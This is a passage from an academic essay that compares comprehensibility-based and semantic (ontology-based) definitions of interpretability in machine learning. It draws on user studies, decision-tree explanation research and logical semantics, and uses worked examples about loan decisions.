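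So the number of trees or rules doesn't reliably measure how hard a forest is to comprehend. Lisboa and colleagues are probably right about typical forests, but "too many rules" is at best part of the reason. People who agree that interpretability comes in degrees can still rank the two forests in opposite orders if one of them counts rules and the other looks at whether the inputs interact. Unlike a vague boundary, this disagreement about what to measure is a problem.

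### Comprehensible to whom?

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* calls interpretability a very subjective concept and therefore hard to formalise, because one person may be able to interpret what another cannot. For example, a statistician may know from experience how random forests behave and which mistakes they tend to make. The loan officer can read the trees but may not know why they are averaged, and the applicant may never have seen a decision tree.

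"Comprehensible" can have a definite meaning once we specify who has to do the comprehending, just as whether a flat is affordable has a factual answer once we know the tenant. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties a model's degree of interpretability to how well a given person, called the judge, can understand its decision process from the model alone. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) regard the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question, but they also begin by naming a "target entity", which can be an expert, a group, an idealised user or another AI system. They derive the conditions from assumptions about that entity and expect different assumptions to give different theories.

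In *Position*, Barbiero and colleagues use a student and a researcher to illustrate how interpretability depends on the person. The student can reason only about linear models, in which the expected output is wC for some concept C, such as an applicant's debt. The researcher can also reason about quadratic models, of the form w₁C + w₂C², so only the researcher can understand how a quadratic model behaves. If the researcher called such a model interpretable and the student denied it, they would not contradict each other, provided that each was speaking for himself.

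Miller's definition already includes this person as an observer, and Lisboa and colleagues specify experts in the field. The complaint applies better to unqualified statements such as "decision trees are interpretable". Sokol and Vogt point out that such statements conceal assumptions about the audience. Calling a model inherently transparent assumes observers who judge it to be so, and calling it interpretable because it respects domain constraints assumes that they have technical and domain expertise. Groups raise a further problem, because some cardiologists will understand a model that others don't, and Lisboa and colleagues do not say how many experts must understand it.

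Naming the person settles only who must comprehend the model. The example of the student and the researcher is clear because Barbiero and colleagues also specify which functions each can reason about. If the bank required only that the forest be interpretable to its loan officers, people could still disagree about whether reading the trees was enough.

### Interpretation as an operation on explanations

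In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) attribute much of the confusion to treating "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. They argue that neural networks are already explainable under four standard philosophical accounts of explanation. In Hempel and Oppenheim's account, one of the four, explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one law or law-like statement. Replacing a law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly imply it makes the deduction longer, but still valid. Complexity can therefore make an explanation harder to understand, but it doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

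If their argument works for neural networks, it should also work for the forest. The bank could explain a refusal by listing the 500 trees, the applicant's data and the rule for averaging, from which the refusal follows. This explanation would be complete, but nobody at the bank could understand it. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpreting such an explanation means producing a more understandable one from it. They distinguish approximative interpretations from isomorphic ones. Fitting one small tree that imitates the forest would be approximative, while redrawing a forest of one-question trees as ten curves would presumably be isomorphic, since nothing is lost.

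This proposal improves on the original definition in one respect, because it requires only a comparison between two explanations. People can often tell that ten curves are easier to understand than 500 trees, even without a theory of understanding. But "more understandable" still contains the disputed word, and some comparisons are hard. The small tree is easier to follow than the forest, but it gets some of the forest's decisions wrong, so a loan officer who relied on it might understand the forest less well.

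Beisbart and Räz reject the proposal for other reasons. They find the distinction between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative, and observe that computer scientists would be unlikely to work so hard on explainability if every network were already explainable. They also think the distinction departs from how people use the words. Researchers who want to interpret a network are usually trying to understand the network itself, not to simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would prefer to treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as equivalent and to explicate both in terms of understanding.

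### Whether anyone needs the word

Krishnan draws a more radical conclusion from the lack of a clear meaning. According to Beisbart and Räz, she argued in 2020 that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justifying a model's use, detecting discrimination, or combining a model's output with human judgement. Since people can describe these goals without mentioning interpretability, she concludes, they should pursue them directly. Erasmus and colleagues report that Krishnan also thinks the search for definitions encourages people to treat every problem with opaque models as a lack of transparency, when there may be other solutions.

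Her argument works well for some purposes. The bank can find out whether the forest refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men by using data on the two groups, without anyone having to comprehend the trees. Erasmus and colleagues concede that her point about other solutions is compelling but deny that it is a reason to stop defining the term, especially when people confuse it with other terms.

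Beisbart and Räz think that Krishnan moves too quickly. Understanding a model may be valuable in itself, and even if it isn't, it may be useful for almost any purpose, as money is. A loan officer who understands the forest may, for example, notice a fault that nobody had thought to test for. But understanding is harder than money to transfer from one purpose to another. The applicant who knows that a debt ratio of 35% would have been enough can use this to get a loan, but the same knowledge is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether the forest is safe to use next year.

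## Can comprehensibility be defined by testing people?

Defenders of the comprehensibility account can define comprehension as doing well on a specified test, rather than defining it with a near-synonym. Teachers use a similar method when they ask a child questions about a passage to find out whether the child has understood it, and they need no theory of understanding to mark the answers. Two people who disagree about whether loan officers comprehend the bank's forest could give the officers the test.

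### A comprehension test for programs

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, modelled their definition on these school tests. They wanted to apply a standard that the AI pioneer Donald Michie had proposed in 1988. Michie's weak criterion requires only that a learning program predict better as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the data. Muggleton and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown that a program met the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no workable measure of comprehension.

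They propose three measures of a program P, two of which also depend on a population S of people.

- *Comprehensibility*, C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which members of S can use P to classify new cases, drawn at random, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again.
- *Inspection time*, T(S, P), is the mean time they spend studying P before they use it.
- *Textual complexity*, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicates (symbols for properties and relations), function symbols and variables occur in P.

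Suppose four loan officers study a small decision tree, put it away, and predict whether it would approve each of ten new applications. They get 10, 9, 9 and 8 right, so C = 36/40 = 0.9. If they studied the tree for 20, 30, 30 and 40 seconds, T is 30 seconds. Four applicants take the same test and get 8, 6, 5 and 5 right, so for them C = 24/40 = 0.6. The same tree has a different C for each population, which addresses the complaint that "comprehensible" leaves out the person who has to comprehend.

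These scores mean little without a baseline. If the tree approves half of all applications, a person can score about 0.5 by guessing, so applicants who score about 0.5 have learned very little from it. If it approves nine in ten, anybody could score about 0.9 by always answering "approve", without seeing the tree. The definition doesn't correct for this, though an experimenter could by testing a second group that hasn't studied the tree.

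The test would probably give the bank's forest of 500 trees a low score. Officers who had read all the trees and put them away would have to rely mostly on what they already knew about lending. If a computer ran the forest for them, they would get every answer right. The test therefore has to stop people from looking at the program again, because otherwise every model would count as comprehensible given a good enough calculator.

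### Family relations without the names

Muggleton and colleagues tested people on programs in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. In one program, X is p of Y if X is p1 of somebody who is p1 of Y, and X is p1 of Y if X is Y's father or mother. A reader can work out that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". Researchers call a symbol like p1 an invented predicate, because a learning program can create it to shorten its rules. Without p1, defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules, one for every combination of fathers and mothers over three generations. With p1, the definition's textual complexity falls from 96 to 24 by Muggleton and colleagues' measure.

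The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken at least one course in Prolog. They studied programs for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", each under the label p. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter strings in place of the family members' names. All the students answered seven questions about each program, for example whether p held between two given people, and tried to give p a meaningful name.

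Students who named a relation correctly answered more of the questions about it:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly (of 78) | Mean score out of 7, correct name | Mean score out of 7, incorrect name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

One explanation is that recognising a familiar relation lets people answer from what they know about families, without working through the rules. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, some students' notes showed that they had named the relations before answering, without being told to. But students who are good at working through rules may also be better at recognising what the rules describe, and Muggleton and colleagues accept this possibility. Telling some of the Osnabrück students to name the relation first didn't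 improve their answers.

Muggleton and colleagues also conclude that programs were easier to comprehend when the rules used familiar names rather than anonymous symbols. Replacing "father" with q1 leaves a program's logic unchanged, so this result suggests that people's performance depends partly on what the symbols mean to them, even though the definition of C doesn't mention meaning. The size of the effect is unclear because the article doesn't give the two groups' mean scores.

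The other two measures gave weaker results. Students who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time is a poor substitute for a test of accuracy. Shorter programs were not generally easier to understand. The invented predicate seemed to help only with "great-grandparent", where it saved the most text, and only when the symbols were anonymous and students named the relation last. Even then, the effect was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.09). This counts against using brevity as a stand-in for comprehension, as Lisboa and colleagues do when they include sparsity among their criteria.

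The trial did not quite follow the definition. The students saw the program again with the first question, so their scores may partly reflect how well they could use the program while looking at it.

### Teaching people a rule they could not find

In a second trial, Muggleton and colleagues tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. They disguised the "grandparent" problem as one from an invented branch of chemistry, in which students had to work out which combinations were "exothermic". A learning program called Metagol had found the correct rules from a few examples.

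Of the 43 students, 22 first tried to find the rules themselves from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one got it right. Without that student, the group's mean score on the seven questions was 1.76, which rose to 5.24 after they saw Metagol's rules. The other 21 students saw the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. Since this second group had not attempted the questions before, practice is unlikely to explain most of the first group's improvement.

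The trial shows that people can learn from a machine to use a rule they could not have found in the data themselves. Defining comprehensibility by performance made it possible to test Michie's criterion, which could not have been tested with only the instruction that a program be "understandable". However, the trial covered only four short rules, and the students already knew Prolog.

### Which task should people perform?

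Muggleton and colleagues ask people to predict what a program will do. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo had already proposed in 2016 that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Their definition applies to any kind of model, not just logic programs, but it doesn't specify how accurate or how quick the user has to be.

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat prediction as one of several tasks that an experimenter might choose. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. In a forced choice, they see two explanations and pick the better one. These tasks can give different results for the same person. For example, a clerk may follow a decision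 tree to a refusal without knowing what the applicant could change to get the loan.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to how close they come to real use.

1. *Application-grounded* evaluation involves real users and real tasks. Researchers might give doctors a diagnostic model and its explanations and measure whether they make better diagnoses. An important comparison is how much explanations written by people help with the same task.
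2. *Human-grounded* evaluation involves real people but simpler tasks, which laypeople can often do. Muggleton and colleagues' trials are of this kind.
3. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a formal property, such as the depth of a tree, as a stand-in for the quality of an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property is a good stand-in.

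They treat the links between the levels as open questions. To investigate them, they suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in the cells, then looking for the underlying factors that explain the pattern. They don't assume there is only one factor.

Muggleton and colleagues describe an older experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which people who learned why a system had behaved in a certain way understood it better than people who learned why it had not behaved in some other way, though the second group still performed adequately. This result fits poorly with Miller's emphasis on contrastive explanation. It also counts against equating understanding with performance, since a researcher could find low understanding and adequate performance in the same group only by measuring the two separately.

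### Predicting a model and catching its errors

The best evidence that different tasks can give conflicting results comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They published their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the United States, recruited online. The participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City.

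In the first experiment, the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everybody saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose and rounded the predictions so that they were the same in all four conditions, except for one unusual apartment. So if the groups behaved differently, it was because of how the model was presented. For each new apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

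People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, as most researchers would expect of a small, transparent model. But people who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than those who saw no weights. Judged by forward simulation, revealing the weights made the eight-feature linear model less comprehensible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this pattern in an analysis they had not planned, though it appeared again in their second experiment.

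Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. Those who saw the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have made smaller errors on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there are, so it greatly overprices an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical national levels, gave the same result. For a less extreme apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how far people departed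 from the model's prediction.

Two further experiments helped to explain this. When participants wrote down estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the last experiment they were worse again, but the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange apartment. They also noticed that people with the black box estimated the price better, although these people understood the model less well and seemed to assume, wrongly, that it would take the strange layout into account.

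Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that users' behaviour, rather than model builders' intuitions, should define what is interpretable. However, their results show that "behaviour" is too general. The clear two-feature model does best when the test is predicting the model's output, ties with the black box when the test is making good use of the model, and does worse than the black box when the test is catching a serious error. They seem to recognise this, since they regard interpretability as not directly measurable and as affecting different outcomes differently. A definition based on performance therefore has to name the task as well as the population.

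The results may not extend to experts with more time. Seeing the model's weights made participants less likely to notice its mistakes, but it helped the researchers find them. They designed the strange apartments after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

### Trees built with an ontology

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested whether domain knowledge makes explanations easier to use. They started from Trepan, an older algorithm that explains a neural network by building a decision tree that imitates it. Trepan generally chooses each question in the tree by information gain, which measures how much the question reduces uncertainty about the network's answer.

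Suppose the network approves 8 of 16 applicants. The uncertainty, or entropy, is then 1 bit, as for a fair coin. A question that separated all the approved applicants from the refused ones would have a gain of 1 bit. A question that sent 8 applicants down each branch, with 6 approvals in one and 2 in the other, would leave about 0.81 bits of uncertainty in each branch, so its gain would be about 0.19 bits.

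Confalonieri and colleagues' version, Trepan Reloaded, also uses an ontology, here meaning a machine-readable file. Their example ontology for loans states, among other things, that a loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan and that gender is a quality. The algorithm prefers features that the file links to more general concepts, because the researchers expected people to find these easier to understand. It may therefore choose such a feature over one that separates the cases slightly better.

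In an online study, participants used decision trees about finance and medicine. The researchers measured how quickly and correctly participants answered on four kinds of task, how confident they felt, how easy they found the trees, and how similar their free-text answers were. By these measures, trees from Trepan Reloaded were significantly more understandable than trees from the original algorithm, and they imitated the neural networks almost as well.

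The agreement between these measures makes the result more convincing than a stronger feeling of confidence alone would. But the study compares two choices of meaningful features, not meaningful terms with meaningless ones as Muggleton and colleagues did, so it supports the use of general concepts more directly than it supports the semantic account. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, still list evaluating how well people understand ontology-based explanations among the field's challenges.

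### Finding the reason by hand

A person who can predict a model's output may still explain it poorly. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) defines comprehensibility by the ability to explain. It calls a model comprehensible if a person can inspect it without a computer and find a set of features that is sufficient for a given prediction, but would not be if any feature were removed.

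Suppose a model assigns class c to a case v. A set of features is sufficient if the model also assigns class c to every possible case that has the same values as v for those features. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A prediction can have several irreducible sets, and some can be larger than others.

A bank might decide on loans with a decision tree that first tests whether an applicant owns a home. Both branches then test whether she has missed a payment, and if she has, the bank refuses her. Homeowners with no missed payments get the loan, while other applicants with no missed payments face a further test on income. If a homeowner with a missed payment asks why the bank refused her, a clerk who reads out her path through the tree will mention both facts. But the missed payment was sufficient by itself, and owning a home made no difference,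 because the bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment.

The clerk could get full marks on Muggleton and colleagues' test and still make this mistake. The mistake is a failure of understanding, because the applicant might conclude that owning a home had counted against her. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause, which Miller recommends, similarly excludes irrelevant facts.

Decision lists, in which a computer tries rules in order until one applies, can mislead people more seriously. In one of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples, the first rule assigns class 1 to cases with features 1 and 3, and the second assigns class 0 to remaining cases with features 2, 4 and 6. When the second rule decides a case, those three features are not enough to explain the result, because a case that also had features 1 and 3 would receive class 1. People may still be tempted to cite only those three.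 One correct explanation, from which nothing can be removed, is that the case has features 4 and 6 and lacks feature 3. Feature 2 is unnecessary because a later rule assigns class 0 to such cases without it. To find this explanation, a person has to consider the rules before and after the one that applied.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev had proved in earlier work with Izza that, for any number of features, there is a decision tree with a path that tests all of them even though one is sufficient for the prediction. They also measured such redundancy in trees and lists that standard algorithms had learned from public datasets. They started with the explanation that a person would probably read off the model, such as the whole path through a tree, and used a computer to remove unnecessary features until all the remaining ones were needed. If this removes three of five features, the redundancy is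 60%.

Many datasets included some cases with no redundancy. But on the worst datasets, redundancy averaged about 60% for trees from one algorithm and about 50% for decision lists, and some explanations had 80% or more. Another tree, proposed by other researchers for diagnosing coronary artery disease, has a path with 19 tests, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that at least ten were unnecessary for the path's diagnosis.

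They infer that even decision trees and lists need a computer to explain them. The measurements show that reading off a path often gives a redundant answer, but no people took part, so the measurements don't show that people could do no better. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is functionally-grounded evaluation of a definition that refers to human abilities. An experimenter could give people trees of various sizes, ask them for irreducible explanations, and count how many they find.

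Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also consider the question of why a model did not give another answer. They prove that determining whether any change to the features would change a decision list's prediction is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every list as lists get longer. They think it would be unrealistic to expect people to do it. This is a good argument about long lists, but NP-completeness does not imply that short lists are difficult. Most people could probably say what would change the prediction of Rudin's three-rule model.

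### Understanding or following a rule?

Muggleton and colleagues illustrate their idea with a short passage for schoolchildren about whether dolphins are cleverer than chimpanzees, followed by a question about which animals people think may be the cleverest. A child who had never heard of dolphins could answer "dolphins" by noticing which word the passage connects with being cleverer. The teacher would mark the answer correct, but the child would have learned nothing about dolphins.

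Tests of models raise the same worry. The students who applied Metagol's rules to an invented chemistry could not have known what the rules were about, because the rules did not describe anything real. In a user study for *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), the researchers told participants that the answers depended only on the structure of the models, not on prior knowledge, and asked them to ignore any way in which the models failed to reflect reality. These instructions make sense for testing whether people can follow a model, since participants might otherwise answer from what they know about the subject. But a person could then do very well with a model whose variables meant nothing to them.

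Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's definition is more demanding but has the same limitation. In most of their worked examples the features are numbered variables, so a logician might find every correct explanation without knowing whether the model concerned loans or heart disease.

Defenders of performance tests can reply that following a rule is a large part of understanding a model. Muggleton and colleagues test people on new cases, so memorising answers isn't enough to succeed. People who pass and can also say what would change an output and which features were unnecessary can do most of what Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require for grasping a representation. They understand how the model works, though they may not understand what it is about or why anyone should believe it.

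*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* makes a related distinction between explainable and explained models. A model is explainable if experts understand it and know how to apply it to new cases. It is explained only if they also accept it because it agrees with what they know about the domain. Kepler's laws, for example, accurately described how the planets move before anyone had a theory of why. An astronomer of the time could have used the laws to make excellent predictions without being able to explain the motion, so a test of prediction would not show whether a model is explained or only explainable.

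However, some performance tests depend on what the terms mean. Participants in the apartment experiments could tell that the model had made a mistake only because they knew that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms. With anonymous labels instead of "bedrooms" and "bathrooms", they would have had no reason to find 1 and 3 a strange combination. Muggleton and colleagues' definition covers only the ability to apply a program, so a test of this other kind of understanding needs a task that requires knowing what the symbols stand for.

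## What does it mean to define interpretability by reference to an ontology?

The semantic account starts from whether people know what a model's symbols stand for, which most tests of comprehension leave out. Logicians use "interpretation" for the link between symbols and things. The semantic account builds on this notion and also requires that a particular person or group recognise those things.

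### Interpretation in logic

In logic, a formal language starts as a set of symbols with no meaning. To interpret it, a logician chooses a domain D, which is a set of things, and a function I that gives each symbol a referent. A name such as "ann" gets one member of D. A predicate such as "Homeowner" gets a set of members, and a relation such as "is married to" gets a set of pairs. A function symbol such as "income" gets a function from members of D to numbers. Every sentence is then either true or false. For example, "Homeowner(ann)" is true if I(ann) is a member of the set I(Homeowner).

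Suppose D contains three loan applicants, Ann, Ben and Cara. Their incomes are £42,000, £18,500 and £15,000, and they have missed 0, 3 and 1 payments. A rule that refuses anyone with an income below £20,000 and more than two missed payments will refuse only Ben.

However, D need not contain people. We could replace the three applicants with three water pumps, and let the same two function symbols stand for a pump's pressure (42,000, 18,500 and 15,000 pascals) and its number of leaks (0, 3 and 1). The same sentences would be true, and the rule would pick out the second pump. The two interpretations have the same structure, so there is no logical reason to prefer one to the other.

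Guizzardi and Guarino (2023) argue in *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation* that interpretation in this sense is not what most people mean by "meaning". They discuss a Tom Gauld cartoon in which a farmer keeps mentioning ham, bacon and sausages. A logician could assign each word a set, but this wouldn't explain why the words are bad news for Maurice, a pig. To get the joke, a reader has to know that these foods are made from pigs. They call the mapping from symbols to such things "real-world semantics", and use "ontology" for the system of kinds and relations that a description is about. By "world" they mean the world as people conceive of it, so two people can have different ontologies.

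A list of the things a word applies to doesn't capture its meaning either. Suppose the bank's customers who have missed a payment happen to be exactly those who live north of the river. "Has missed a payment" and "lives north of the river" then apply to the same people, but they mean different things.

Guarino and his co-authors proposed a solution in 2009, which *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (2025) describes. They treat a concept as a function that takes a possible world, meaning a way things might have been, and returns the set of things the concept applies to in that world. The two predicates about borrowers now differ, because in some possible worlds a person who lives south of the river misses a payment. An ontological commitment assigns such a function to every symbol in a vocabulary, which determines the intended interpretations of the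 language. An ontology in the computing sense is a set of axioms written so that the interpretations that satisfy them match the intended ones as closely as possible.

The match is usually imperfect. In Confalonieri and Guizzardi's example of a university ontology, the axioms for "supervised by" make it asymmetric (if Mike supervises Bob, Bob doesn't supervise Mike) and intransitive (the supervisor of Bob's supervisor is not Bob's supervisor). These axioms exclude many wrong readings, but "is exactly one year younger than" satisfies both. People know what "supervised by" refers to mainly because they already speak English. *Meaning holism and indeterminacy of reference in ontologies* proposes anchoring formal ontologies in natural language, which reduces the indeterminacy the axioms leave without fully controlling it.

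### A definition for models

These ideas are enough to state the semantic account in full. Let M be a model and V the set of its symbols, including those for any quantities that it calculates between input and output. Let I(v) be whatever the symbol v in fact stands for. Let S be a subject, and O_S the subject's ontology in the philosophical sense, meaning the things, properties and relations that S takes to exist. M is interpretable for S if the following hold for every symbol v in V:

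1. v has a referent, I(v).
2. I(v) belongs to O_S.
3. S knows that v stands for I(v).

This definition is a reconstruction. No published text appears to define interpretability in machine learning in exactly this way, though several come close.

The set V has to include the intermediate quantities. If it covered only inputs and outputs, any deep network whose inputs and outputs had names like "income" and "refuse" would count as interpretable, whatever it computed in between.

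The third condition is easy to overlook because the short form of the account requires only that a model's terms refer to things that are meaningful to the subject. Suppose x₇ is the income column in the bank's files. Then x₇ refers to income, which is meaningful to every loan officer, so it satisfies the short form even if no officer knows what x₇ is. The third condition excludes this case. The example also suggests that the fault can be minor, since the bank could correct it with a one-line glossary.

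The second condition concerns what a particular subject recognises, so a machine-readable file can't substitute for O_S. Subjects may also be unable to list their own ontologies. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), Guarino holds that people who use a language commit themselves to a conceptualisation, even unknowingly. For example, a loan officer who counts a missed payment on a joint account against both holders treats missed payments as facts about accounts rather than about people, even if she has never considered the question. Her use of the term "missed payment" may therefore be better evidence of her ontology than her answers to a questionnaire.

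Since the definition applies to symbols one at a time, a model can satisfy it partially. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) allows for this by defining an abstract interpretation as an assignment of "human-friendly" terms to some or all of a model's variables and processes. It calls the interpretation complete when every variable and process has a term. It acknowledges that this definition is not fully formal, because it doesn't specify what makes a term human-friendly. The reference to O_S is meant to supply that criterion.

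"Recognises" and "meaningful" still need explaining, and may be as unclear as "comprehensible", but the semantic account at least divides the problem into smaller questions. Two people who disagree about whether a loan officer comprehends a model may not know where to start, but they can ask her what each term stands for and compare her answers with the bank's records.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues, comes closest to the semantic account. It considers a user with a fixed vocabulary and a way of assigning a meaning to each symbol in it. Meanings can be a matter of degree. For example, a user might judge an object round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and therefore "small and round" to degree 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The paper proposes three premises about when a model is interpretable for such a user.

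- *Concept alignment*: the model and the user must agree on the meaning of each concept. If the user thinks an object is round, the model must too.
- *Concept-prediction dependency*: once the concepts are fixed, the output must be fixed as well. If a model classifies something as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should make no difference.
- *Hypothesis space alignment*: the model may combine concepts only in ways that the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly meaningful, but nobody can process it.

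The first premise is close to the semantic account, though it requires the model and the user to apply a concept in the same way, whereas the reconstructed definition requires only that the subject know what each symbol stands for. The third premise is a form of the comprehensibility account. Barbiero and colleagues require both premises, so their proposal combines the two accounts.

### Four loan rules

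The two accounts give different verdicts on two of the four rules in this table.

| | Named variables | Anonymous variables |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Refuse if income is below £20,000 and missed payments exceed 2. Easy to apply, and the terms are familiar. | Refuse if x₇ is below 20,000 and x₁₉ exceeds 2. Easy to apply, but the terms are unknown. |
| Very long | A thousand conditions on income, missed payments, rent and other familiar facts. Too long to apply by hand, but the terms are familiar. | The same thousand conditions on x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Too long to apply by hand, and the terms are unknown. |

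Anyone can apply the short anonymous rule. If x₇ is 18,500 and x₁₉ is 3, the answer is "refuse", and a person who remembered the rule would get full marks on Muggleton and colleagues' test. But if a neutral label like "class 1" also replaced "refuse", the person wouldn't know whether they were deciding on loans or inspecting pumps.

Readers who don't know what the variables mean can miss errors and legal problems in the rule. Suppose someone had typed the second condition the wrong way round, so that the rule refused people when x₁₉ was below 2. Readers of the named version would see that the bank was turning away its most reliable customers, while readers of the anonymous version would apply the rule without noticing anything odd. If x₁₉ were the number of children an applicant had, the rule might be unlawful, but nobody could object on those grounds without knowing what x₁₉ was.

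A loan officer is in the opposite position with the long named rule. She can understand any single condition and object to it, for instance because it treats a month of parental leave as unemployment. But she can't work out by hand what the rule will decide, and she probably has little idea how the conditions work together. Under the semantic account, this rule is interpretable. Many people would find that hard to accept, which is a reason to add a limit on complexity, as Barbiero and colleagues do.

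Those who hold the comprehensibility account might deny that it makes the short anonymous rule interpretable. Miller's observer must understand the cause of a decision, and it is debatable whether someone understands a cause she knows only as "x₇". Lisboa and colleagues' experts must use their domain knowledge, which doesn't help with a variable they can't identify. Both replies are reasonable, but they make comprehension depend partly on what the terms refer to, which is the main claim of the semantic account. The two accounts clearly differ on this rule only if comprehending a model means being able to follow and apply it.

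### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers wanted learned models to use meaningful terms long before deep learning. Michalski required learned descriptions to resemble an expert's in meaning and in structure, and these two requirements correspond to the two dimensions of the table. The short anonymous rule may have exactly the structure of an expert's rule without its meaning, while the long named rule uses the expert's terms in a structure that no expert would produce. Only the short named rule resembles an expert's rule in both ways. Michalski's standard may be too strict, because it seems to exclude a clear and meaningful rule that no expert would have thought of.

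Doran and colleagues separate the two dimensions. By their definitions, the short anonymous rule is interpretable, because users can analyse it mathematically, but not comprehensible, because it emits no meaningful symbols. In their example of a comprehensible system, the symbols name objects in a picture, and the user works out that these objects are often found in a factory. The system can emit these symbols even if its mechanism is completely opaque.

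Doran and colleagues compare the two kinds of system with a doctor, who gives patients the high-level indicators that her tests revealed but can take other doctors through a technical line of reasoning. The symbols a system emits refer to things users know, but those things may have had nothing to do with the output. The factory classifier might name chimneys and pipes when it had relied on a grey sky. The second premise of Barbiero and colleagues would exclude this. Doran and colleagues worry instead that people with different background knowledge may build different explanations from the same symbols. They suggest adding a reasoning engine and a knowledge base that states how the concepts behind the symbols are related. Such a knowledge base would serve much the same purpose as an ontology in the computing sense.

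The factory classifier's symbols accompany its output, but researchers have also asked whether the internal parts of a model stand for anything. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* applies the term "semantic interpretability" to work in many areas of AI, including word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which a word appears, and researchers usually compress these lists into fewer dimensions. Murphy and co-authors looked at the dimension on which "pear" had its largest weight in one such model. The words most strongly associated with it were "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and it is hard to say what the dimension could stand for.

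Murphy and co-authors therefore developed a method meant to produce better dimensions, and they called a word's representation interpretable if each of its dimensions was semantically coherent. To measure coherence, they showed people the top five words for a dimension together with an intruder. In the list "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "quickly", "toilet", the intruder "quickly" is easy to spot because the other words all name parts of a house. People can do this without following any of the model's calculations, so the test comes close to measuring the second condition of the semantic account. However, people might recognise a category without knowing how the model uses it, so the test doesn't measure everything that matters.

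Brinton (2017) went further by having a person edit the dimensions. At each step, the model's designer removes every word that doesn't fit the general category the others suggest, and the procedure then computes the next dimension. This makes the model conform to the designer's ontology, even if its dimensions originally stood for nothing the designer recognised. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* points out that Brinton presents no feasibility study, and that the approach could require too much human work to be practical for a large collection of texts.

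"Meaning" can also refer to why something matters rather than what a word stands for. Broniatowski's NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), mostly uses the word in this sense. He contrasts interpreting an output with explaining it, by which he means describing the mechanism that produced it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow. For the driver, the interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

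One of Broniatowski's examples also fits the semantic account well. In it, an algorithm recommends that a landlord reject an applicant with no rental history. A full explanation would list the coefficients of the algorithm's equation and show that the applicant's result fell below the threshold. An interpretation would relate the decision to her lack of a rental history. She can understand this without knowing anything about machine learning, as long as she knows why landlords care about rental histories.

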